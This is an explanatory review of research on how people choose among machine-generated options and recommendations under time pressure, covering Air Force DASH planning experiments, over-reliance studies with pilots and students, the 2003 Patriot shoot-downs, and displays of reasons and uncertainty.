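The top four options are all in the same field. The operator has to read 16 numbers but learns little beyond what is in the first row. If there are people in the field, all four options may fail. The airfield isn't on the list, though it scored only one point less than the fourth option.

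Another method is to show the best option on each criterion, which here means the lake for safety and the airfield for the other two. This list is short and varied, but it leaves out any option that is good on every criterion without being the best on one, such as the field, which has the highest total.

"Modelling to generate alternatives" looks for options that are good but differ from one another. For example, it might find three ways to get a vehicle somewhere within 20 minutes, one that saves fuel, one that is hard to detect and one that reduces later maintenance. A simple version works like this:

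1. The computer puts the option with the highest total on the list.
2. It drops every option that scores too far below the first, say by more than 10 points.
3. It adds the remaining option that differs most from those already on the list, and repeats this until the list is long enough.

In the example, the north end of the field comes first. The airfield's marks differ from those of the north end by a total of 11, the lake's by 10, and those of the other parts of the field by at most 2. The airfield therefore comes second and the lake third, so the operator has three real alternatives. With a limit of 5 points instead of 10, the lake would drop out.

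The result also depends on what counts as a difference between options. Two fields with identical marks may be miles apart, so a crowd in one wouldn't affect the other. An operator who needs a fallback probably cares more about whether two options could fail for the same reason than whether their marks differ.

The computer can also filter out dominated options, keeping them in reserve. Fouse describes a planner for moving military containers on commercial ships. It searches for plans that no other plan dominates, then displays them so the user can pick one or refine the search. In the table, filtering would remove the middle and south end of the field, which the north end dominates. The filter removes fewer options as the number of criteria rises. If marks are random and unrelated, the chance that one of two options dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two criteria, 1 in 8 with four, and 1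 in 128 with eight.

There is little evidence on which method leads to better choices. In an experiment, Behymer and colleagues compared showing the top four options by points with showing the best option on each criterion, and found that neither was clearly better.

### Thousands of options in an hour

Recent software can generate far more options than any display can hold. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools, which military staff tried in simulated battles.

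The second experiment, in July, was about choosing which weapon system to use against a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone, with about the same accuracy. A single correction to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

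Officials have given very different figures for how much faster the tools were. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that they were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 120 times faster for a whole list and 400 times faster per option. These figures can't all measure the same thing, so they show only that the tools were much faster.

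Claude also said that some of the options wouldn't have worked, and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* cites a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without considering the weather. An operator has to know something about the weapon and the weather to notice such a mistake, and a longer list leaves less time to think about each option.

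The third experiment, in September, required fuller plans that included supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. The Air Force reported initial results on DVIDS, the US military's media service, saying the tools were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were valid, compared with 97% for the best systems.

This comparison favours the tools in several ways, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The staff had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data, and one participant had only two years' training. The team behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets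 and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% describes the staff in general.

None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that people can carry out. The results come from the Air Force itself. They mostly measure how quickly people and machines produce options, and give little evidence of how well people choose among them.

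### Can people judge that many?

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If an operator spent 2 seconds on each solution, one problem would take 10 minutes and all 20 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, more than three times as long as the exercise.

DefenseScoop reports that the tools ranked the available weapon systems, often with reasons, and the battle managers chose from the ranked list. An operator who chooses from a ranked list depends on the ranking to put good options near the top, and has to check a recommendation as well as compare options.

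Even a short list from a good tool needs checking. If 97% of options are valid and errors occur independently, about one in four ten-option lists will contain at least one invalid option. If only 70% are valid, almost every list will. Errors probably cluster, though, because a tool that doesn't account for the weather will make the same mistake on every cloudy day. Some lists would then be entirely valid and others mostly invalid, and comparing the options within a list wouldn't reveal the problem.

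A long list can still help people find options they wouldn't have thought of. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A list of the four best aircraft wouldn't have led him to consider a satellite, which is another reason to show different kinds of options.

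Later experiments have combined the tools but have not settled the question about people's judgment. In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force tested software that worked out what could be done about a target, matched weapons to it and built the full plan. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said the aim was to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". The analysis was unfinished when he spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, but early trends again suggested faster decisions.

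Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the experiment's research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". The published accounts of both 2026 experiments give no figures for how often people picked a good option or rejected a bad one.

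Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in lists of different lengths and recording how often operators catch them. They would also need to record how good the final choice was, because an operator who misses several bad options may still pick a good one.

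## What a recommendation does to speed and accuracy

A recommendation should save time, because checking one option takes less work than comparing four. But an operator who accepts it without checking can't be more accurate than the system that made it. Researchers have planted errors in recommendations and counted how often people follow them.

### Ranked missiles on paper

Cummings and Guerlain tested a ranking on a printed copy of their missile matrix before they built the matrix on screen. In one version, each missile that could reach the new target had a circle next to its remaining decision time, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. A formula set the shade by combining the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling.

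Sixty-four University of Virginia undergraduates took part after about 90 minutes of training and a quiz that six others failed. Each student solved two problems, one with the circles and one without. For each problem, they listened to a briefing, looked at a projected map and marked their answer on the sheet while another student timed them with a stopwatch. For half the students, the problem with the circles came with an intelligence report that the formula couldn't take into account and that made the formula's top choice wrong.

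The students chose significantly faster with the ranking (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001), but they weren't significantly more accurate overall (p = .222). They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = .024).

That last figure compares wrong rankings with right ones, so it doesn't show that a wrong ranking is worse than none. It's also weaker evidence than it looks, because Cummings and Guerlain used a test designed for pairs of answers from the same person, but each student saw either a right ranking or a wrong one, not both. The students with a wrong ranking also had an extra report, which may have made their problem harder with or without the circles.

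The students took no longer when the ranking was wrong. Many of them may not have noticed that the report contradicted the circles, since anyone who noticed and tried to work out which to believe would probably have slowed down.

Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of the next prototype mainly as a precaution. The new missile had no operators yet, so nobody knew how experienced people would make the choice, and sending a million-dollar missile to the wrong place could have severe consequences. They planned to reconsider the ranking once tests of the new prototype had shown how people chose.

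A paper test couldn't have settled the question. The times on a printed sheet don't count down, so the students lost no options while they thought, and nothing happened after they marked an answer.

### When a recommendation pays

The overall result also depended on the error rate the researchers chose for their ranking. The ranking was wrong half the time, and one that was right 95% of the time might well have made the students more accurate.

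Three quantities determine whether a recommendation helps. Call the share of recommendations that are right r, and the operator's accuracy without any recommendation u. The third, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches and replaces with the right option. If the operator always accepts a right recommendation, then

accuracy with the recommendation = r + (1 − r)c

and the recommendation helps if this is more than u. The table shows the result for an operator who would get 70% of choices right alone. (The numbers are invented.)

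| Recommendations that are right | Operator catches no errors | Catches 20% | Catches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% | 97.5% |

The break-even point is r = (u − c)/(1 − c). If this operator catches 20% of the errors, the recommendation has to be right at least 62.5% of the time to be worth having.

If c equals u, the operator is as accurate when the recommendation is wrong as they would be alone, so even poor recommendations can't lower their accuracy. Recommendations do harm only when seeing a wrong one makes the operator less accurate than they would have been alone, as happens with over-reliance.

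An operator can also be too suspicious of recommendations. Suppose an operator who is right 70% of the time alone receives recommendations that are right 80% of the time. If they correct half of the wrong recommendations but replace a fifth of the right ones with something worse, their accuracy is 74%, only slightly better than working alone.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but machines tend to fail in unusual situations, where mistakes may do more harm. A correct recommendation raises this operator's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while a wrong one lowers it to 20%. If mistakes do five times as much harm in the cases where the recommendation is wrong, it has to be right about 89% of the time to prevent as much harm as it causes.

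Time pressure lowers the accuracy operators can reach alone, but it also leaves them less time to check a recommendation. Suppose an operator working alone runs out of time in a quarter of cases, and a late answer counts as wrong. Their accuracy falls from 70% to 52.5%. A recommendation that lets them answer in time needs to be right only 41% of the time to match that, provided they still catch 20% of its errors. If they catch none, it needs to be right 52.5% of the time.

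### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft is a good test of recommendations because pilots often can't see it. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a survey of regional airline pilots, based on 386 replies to 6,407 questionnaires, in which 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Looking doesn't work for the tail, which pilots can't see, and works badly at night. The survey also found that pilots had gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. The 6% response rate makes the percentages rough, but pilots seem to need help detecting ice.

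The same project developed a system to detect ice from its effect on how the aircraft flies. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two ways of presenting the system's results to 27 pilots. Nine pilots had a status display, which described the icing, nine had a command display, which showed them what to do about it, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, which varied in whether the system was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

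Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots who had no display, especially with commands and when the icing was unfamiliar. The missile experiment did not include this comparison with unaided people.

A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and while choosing may notice that the report doesn't match how the aircraft is behaving. A pilot who is given a command doesn't have to make that choice, and so may miss the mismatch. But wrong status information also did harm, so leaving the response to the pilot protects only partly against errors. Confusing wing ice with tail ice is dangerous because the usual recovery from a stalled wing is roughly the opposite of the recovery from a stalled tail.

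Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No aid is perfect, so taken literally, this would rule out commands in such work. The calculation above suggests that commands are still worthwhile if they are right often enough or if people would otherwise be too slow. For example, airliners' collision-avoidance systems give commands to climb or descend because pilots don't have time to work out an escape from a description of the traffic. The icing experiment, with nine pilots in each group, was too small to show how reliable a command has to be.

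### Routes around a storm

A recommendation can also affect which options people think about. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to decide how to change a flight's route around bad weather. All of them had the same weather data, but each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

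- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the request version, the pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version and nine of the ten with the request version took the computer's route, but only two of the ten who had to sketch their own routes did. Six of the pilots who sketched stayed farther from the storm.

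Layton and colleagues traced the difference to how people drew a route. Pilots who sketched one had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft could either turn towards its destination, close to the storm, or stay north for longer. Looking at that choice made them wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. They didn't question the forecast, which the computer treated as certain.

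Both routes were reasonable, so the computer's suggestion did no harm here. The researchers hadn't predicted the result and admitted that, like the pilots, they had overlooked the uncertainty.

The computer helped in the second case. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Three of the sketchers hadn't looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

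In the third case, the computer's first suggestion had a planted weakness. It passed between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose that route, compared with three who had the request version and one who had to sketch. The researchers expected this pattern, but the groups were small. Even if the version made no difference, a gap as large as four against one would occur about three times in ten.

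Most pilots with the automatic version explored alternatives to its suggestion. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three with the request version. But several of them drew a western route and rejected it because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

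The recommendation had become the default, and an alternative had to be better to replace it. Encouraging operators to look at alternatives may therefore not be enough if they reject an alternative for one flaw and never look for flaws in the recommendation. A decision matrix could help because it shows the same criteria for every option.

People also made serious mistakes without a suggestion. One sketcher arrived at the same dangerous route by choosing one leg at a time, and another went all the way around the eastern side of the storm, using 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. In a fourth case, which had fewer plausible routes, the suggestion made no clear difference.

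### Do people lean on the machine when time runs short?

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied what happens as a deadline gets closer. Their 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which would obey fixed rules on matters such as warhead type but usually wasn't the best available. In one of the two scenarios, an order reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

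The odds of using the computer more were twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of asking for a plan would have a two in three chance. The quality of the final plans didn't differ significantly.

Time pressure isn't the only possible explanation for the increase in requests for help. The participants also had to make two plans instead of one, which gave them more occasions to ask. The confidence interval is wide, and trained Navy planners might behave differently.

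Some participants said they refused to use a plan that they knew wasn't the best, and they seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed. Several said afterwards that they should have asked the computer for a new plan but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best result under pressure trusted the computer's plan as good enough, asked for one after the new order and then reassigned a pair of missiles.

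This seems a good way to use an imperfect recommendation when a rough answer is much better than none. It worked because the plan was always valid, so the participant only had to improve it. A plan with a hidden error would have needed a different kind of check.

### Advice before or after a first answer

One way to keep people thinking is to ask for their own answer before showing them the machine's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared this with showing the advice straight away. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using rules that linked symptoms to treatments. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The computer recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its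 own.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. About half saw two countdowns, one showing the time left and one allowing 60 seconds per alien, with 20 seconds to revise an answer after late advice. They could go over time. Another group saw a random mixture of the arrangements in the table.

| | Score | Seconds per answer | Gave the same answer as bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
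| No countdown, no advice | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No countdown, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No countdown, advice after an answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Countdown, no advice | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Countdown, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Countdown, advice after an answer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes recommendations of inferior medicines as well as wrong ones. Some people would have chosen the same medicine without help, so the last column overstates how many copied the advice.

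Without a countdown, seeing the advice first made no significant difference to anything measured. With a countdown, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and agreed with bad advice more often, but they scored about the same.

Asking people to answer before seeing the advice hardly changed the scores, partly because there was little to gain. It cut agreement with bad advice by 15 percentage points. If that drop was the same for wrong and inferior medicines, and everyone who stopped agreeing had chosen the best medicine instead, the average score would have risen by only 0.045. The actual difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. People who have already committed to an answer may also ignore good advice, which would cancel some of the benefit.

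If the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible, showing the advice first is clearly better. At 41 seconds each, a person treats 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, compared with 22 aliens and about 17 points at 55 seconds each when the advice comes later. For a single irreversible decision, showing the advice later is better if the extra 14 seconds are available, because people are less likely to agree with bad advice.

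The best time to give advice differed between people. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of the session who would tend to copy bad advice in the second. On hard questions with a countdown, those people scored 70% when the advice came after their own answer and 55% when it came first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first. The finding needs repeating because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the people who saw a mixture of arrangements, but it suggests that a system could delay its advice only for those who benefit from answering first.

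Time pressure may also have lasting effects. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the countdown on and off. Once people had worked with the countdown, they kept much the same pace and habits after it was removed.

People still rush when they have to give their own answer before seeing a recommendation. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then see a computer's recommendation, then confirm or change their answer. The computer was wrong about half the reviews, and participants didn't know how accurate it was. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

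Without a limit, people took about 30 seconds. With the limit, they took about 20, leaving about 10 seconds unused. Among those who also saw a written explanation of the verdict, the limit made people significantly worse at switching to the computer's answer when it was right and at keeping their own when the computer was wrong. The effect was less clear in the other groups. Judging reviews for 50 cents each is very different from operating a missile, but the unused time suggests that a countdown can hurry people more than the situation requires.

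### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British military board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

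The board criticised the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles as too broad. It also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had focused on recognising typical threats rather than spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that their operators had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control.

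These cases are more realistic than any experiment but harder to interpret. The Tornado's silence seemed to confirm the computer's label, and the battery lacked the equipment for a full view of the airspace. It is debatable whether accepting the label counts as over-reliance, since the crew had little evidence against it.

The sky over Kuwait also contained far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, which makes false alarms a problem even for good software. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, and the software mislabels 1% of the aircraft as missiles. It will raise ten false alarms for each real one, so only one in eleven of its missile warnings will be correct. For the operator deciding whether to fire, r is one in eleven, even though the software classifies 99% of the aircraft correctly.

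### Remedies and what they cost

In the alien experiment, people under time pressure took about a third longer to decide when they had to give their own judgement before seeing the advice. At that rate, an operator who needs 15 seconds with immediate advice would need about 20 if they had to answer first, which is all the time available in the earlier drone example. An operator with six minutes to redirect a missile would easily have time to answer first. Doing so also gives the operator an answer to use if the recommendation arrives late or not at all.

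The effect of a recommendation depends heavily on how the operator's time is divided between making a first judgement and revising it. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people usually relied on advice less when they had less time to revise their answer. If the first judgement takes up most of the time, the operator may ignore a recommendation that would have corrected a mistake.

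Another remedy is a forced pause. Many European airlines teach pilots a procedure called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). Zhang, Storath and colleagues explain in *Resilience Through Appropriation* that the hyphen stands for a pause between assessing the situation and choosing what to do. A computer could enforce a similar pause by delaying its recommendation. Haduong and Smith cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which such a delay made people less attached to the first answer they saw.

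The earlier calculation can also show how long a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the recommendation is right 80% of the time, and a pause raises the share of errors the operator catches from 20% to 50%. Accuracy then rises from 84% to 90%. If each second of delay does as much harm as losing one percentage point of accuracy, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than six seconds. If the recommendation is right 95% of the time, the same improvement in checking adds only 1.5 points, so the pause must last less than 1.5 seconds.

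A pause is therefore most useful when the recommendation is mediocre or when a holding action limits the harm from delay. It also helps if new evidence is likely to arrive, as it probably would have in the Tornado case. But the Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them, and waiting would have been dangerous if they had been right.

A system can also criticise the operator's choice instead of proposing one. The operator chooses first, and the system responds only if it detects a problem. Zhang and colleagues describe an airline flight from Crete to Hanover that might have benefited from such a system. The landing gear didn't fully retract, which increased fuel consumption, but the captain passed up a landing at nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed just short of the runway. The system would only have had to warn the captain that the fuel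 wouldn't last.

A critic doesn't name a best option, so the operator can't simply accept one. They have to make the whole choice themselves, so a critic doesn't save the time that a recommendation would. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time, and the critic flags 80% of their wrong choices and 10% of their right ones. If the operator corrects half of the flagged mistakes but abandons a fifth of the flagged right choices, their accuracy rises to about 81%. The critic interrupts 31% of decisions. If each interruption takes 5 seconds, the average delay is only about 1.5 seconds per decision, but each interruption comes late, when the operator may have no time left.

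Software that critiques an operator's plan can miss the same problems as software that recommends one. If it treats a weather forecast as certain, it won't flag a route that depends on the forecast, and the operator may take the lack of a warning as approval.

Designers can combine these approaches. Zhang and colleagues showed professional pilots two mock-ups of a tool for choosing an emergency airport. One ranked the airports, but only after the pilot had set the criteria and their order of importance. The other made no recommendation and unobtrusively pointed out data the pilot should know about. To save the pilot time, the ranking tool suggested criteria to suit the type of emergency, but this gives the machine some influence over the ranking again.

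The pilots said they wouldn't trust such a tool blindly, but they also didn't want to work out how far to trust it during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues concluded that support should begin well before the decision. A pilot who uses the tool during uneventful flights can learn where it tends to go wrong while there is time to check its advice.

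## Showing reasons, predictions and uncertainty

An operator can check a recommendation only if the display shows the information behind it. Transparency is how far a system shows its plan, its reasons, the outcome it predicts and its uncertainty. In 2014 the US Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues sorted this information into three levels. Level 1 is what the system is doing, level 2 is why, and level 3 is what it predicts will happen. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness, which are noticing, understanding and predicting. Uncertainty belongs to level 3, but experimenters often add it separately to measure its effect. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how designers have used the levels.

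Suppose software proposes redirecting the drone with the failing engine before it reaches the town. (The wording in the table is invented, and the forecasts come from the earlier example.)

| Level | What the display could show |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Plan | A line on the map that turns west, away from the town |
| 2. Reasons | Engine power is falling. The western route avoids houses, and safety has the highest weight. |
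| 3. Prediction | Danger over in 35 seconds, 1% chance of hurting someone, 12% chance of losing the drone |
| Uncertainty | No wind data west of the town. The forecast assumes calm air. |

If the operator has just seen trees bending on the drone's camera, the last row is the most useful because it lists an assumption they know is wrong. If they saw only the 1%, they would have no reason to doubt that figure. The weights in the second row can also matter, since operators may disagree with them, as several did in the Air Force's 30-second experiment.

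Even level 1 can be missing from a display. One US Army interface for robotic vehicles showed a planned route as a straight line from start to destination, although the vehicle might go around a whole city to get there. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, replaced the line with the full route and asked participants to draw the path they expected the vehicle to take. Their drawings were almost always more accurate with the new display, which is unsurprising because it showed them the route. With a second display, which compared routes on several criteria, all but one participant did better on questions about the vehicle's goals and reasoning. Neither test measured whether people chose better routes.

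### Plan A or plan B

Mercado and colleagues tested the levels on actual choices in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as the second choice. Cha and colleagues add that the vehicles were protecting a coastal base and that participants had two minutes per mission. Participants also received reports on weather, roads and enemy activity that the agent didn't have. These reports made plan B better in three-eighths of the missions, so a participant who always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time.

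A choice was correct if the participant accepted plan A when it was better or chose plan B when it wasn't. Participants chose correctly more often when they could see the agent's reasons as well as its plans. Also showing predictions and some information about uncertainty made little further difference to their choices but increased their trust. Showing more information didn't increase response time or workload.

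The layout may have hidden some of the benefit. The charts for the two plans were placed one above the other, so participants had to compare them one item at a time, and they hardly used the map.

Stowers and colleagues ran a second experiment with a better layout, which put both plans on the same scales in a chart much like the Air Force's Plan Comparison Chart. Every participant saw the plans and reasons. Some displays also included predictions, and others included predictions with uncertainty. An uncertain prediction appeared as a hollow circle instead of a filled one, and yellow text at the same height on the screen gave the cause of the uncertainty, such as the unknown condition of a road.

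Participants chose best when the display included uncertainty. The yellow text probably helped them see which incoming reports to check against the plan. But Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty can make people trust a system less and find it harder to use. Less trust isn't necessarily a problem when an agent's first choice is wrong three times in eight.

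The 2022 systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an experiment in which correct acceptances and correct rejections both increased with transparency, and a similar experiment that replicated the result. But the Army experiments used university participants and simplified displays, and two minutes is much longer than the few seconds a range safety officer has.

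### When more information saves time

In most experiments, explanations don't slow operators' decisions, even though operators have to read them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that in most studies transparency either shortened decisions or made no difference to their length, though it notes an exception.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested 131 Australian undergraduates, who each chose between two vehicles on 200 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how the program weighted the criteria, and on half the missions it also showed how the program had worked out each vehicle's scores. With the fuller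 display, the students chose more accurately and faster, and rated their workload lower.

This is possible because the fuller display did sums that students with the simpler display had to do themselves. Conditions such as rain changed the vehicles' scores, so those students had to find each condition on the map, add or subtract its effect and then weigh the results. The fuller display could also reveal the program's mistakes. In a later version of the task, a rain symbol appeared on the map and, if the program had taken the rain into account, on the vehicle's bar in a graph. If the bar had no symbol, the student could see the mistake without doing any arithmetic.

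An explanation therefore probably saves the operator time if it replaces other work, and slows them down if it only adds something to read. If an operator reads four words a second, a 40-word account of why a drone is turning takes 10 seconds to read, half the time in the earlier drone example. Language models make such accounts easy to produce, but the operator still needs just as long to read them.

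When people decide faster, they may also be checking less. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran the later version of the task with a program that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display again made people faster, but this time not more accurate. When the researchers pooled their experiments with this task, they found improvements in both speed and accuracy, so the accuracy benefit is probably real but may not appear in every study. They also cite earlier work in which transparency did not reduce the harm from severe time pressure.

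These experiments all combined information with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* and found that extra information improved decisions only when people also had a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had none. People without a recommendation seemed to study the information more closely, but this didn't improve their choices. Perhaps they had too much to work out, whereas a recommendation gave the others a specific claim to check.

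### Right more often, but missing more errors

Explanations can persuade people without helping them spot mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which a fuller display made students better overall at telling good advice from bad, but mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. The students also became more inclined to agree with advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another study, by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

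An average can hide this effect. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Plain display | Display with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct choices | 76 | 82 |

With reasons shown, the operator makes six more correct decisions in total but misses ten errors instead of eight. If missing an error does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, showing reasons causes slightly more harm overall (58 units against 56). Experiments should therefore report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, as the better ones do.

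A deadline may make the problem worse, as it did for people who saw written explanations in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment.

Letting operators ask for reasons might help, because people may study information more carefully when they have chosen to see it. In the 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants could choose the fuller display for each mission, and did so 41% of the time. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. They were no more accurate than with a fixed display. The researchers describe another study in which people asked for the information on 68% of trials. Those people decided faster than others who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately. Letting operators ask for reasons can save time, but there is little sign that it makes them more careful.

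### Uncertainty at a glance

Cha and colleagues review several studies in which people shown uncertainty as numerical probabilities decided no better, and sometimes worse, than people shown words such as "likely". They also explain why numbers near 0% and 100% mislead people. A rise from 95% to 99% looks similar to a rise from 50% to 55%, which barely changes the odds, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100.

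Words such as "unlikely" are quick to read but too coarse for some decisions. "Unlikely" describes both 1% and 4%, which call for opposite choices if the threshold for destroying the drone is 2%, as in the earlier example. A display could change colour at the threshold, so the operator sees which side the estimate is on. This is a suggestion, and it requires people to agree on the threshold beforehand.

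Tests of other formats have had mixed results:

- **Blurred icons.** Finger and Bisantz asked people to judge whether an icon was a dove (friendly) or a skull (hostile), and blurred it when the identification was uncertain. People did better with blurred icons alone than when the display also gave probabilities.
- **Colour and line thickness.** In an air-surveillance display by Riveiro and colleagues, red circles marked uncertain positions and thicker lines marked uncertain sensor data. Users needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification than people without these marks.
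- **Opacity.** In Mercado's experiment, a see-through vehicle icon marked an uncertain prediction, with little effect on people's choices. Stowers and colleagues also used faded icons in their more successful display, but together with the hollow circles and the written cause, so the fading may have contributed little.
- **Ratings, odds and percentages.** Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots, with help from a computer that gave its certainty in one of these forms. None of them helped people use its advice better.

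A range can be more useful than a single figure when the operator has a deadline. "Turn complete in 15 seconds" looks safe if 20 seconds remain, but "10 to 25 seconds" shows that the drone might not turn in time. Frequencies can also prevent mistakes. In the earlier Patriot example, "10 of the last 11 warnings were false" would be much harder to misread than the software's 99% success rate with friendly aircraft. Both points are based on arithmetic rather than tests on operators in a hurry.

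The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a simple confidence label. About half the students saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The label made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload, although the students did use it. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and took longer. Pilots in an icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter behaved similarly. A graph of the system's confidence made them less likely to over-rely on its advice, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

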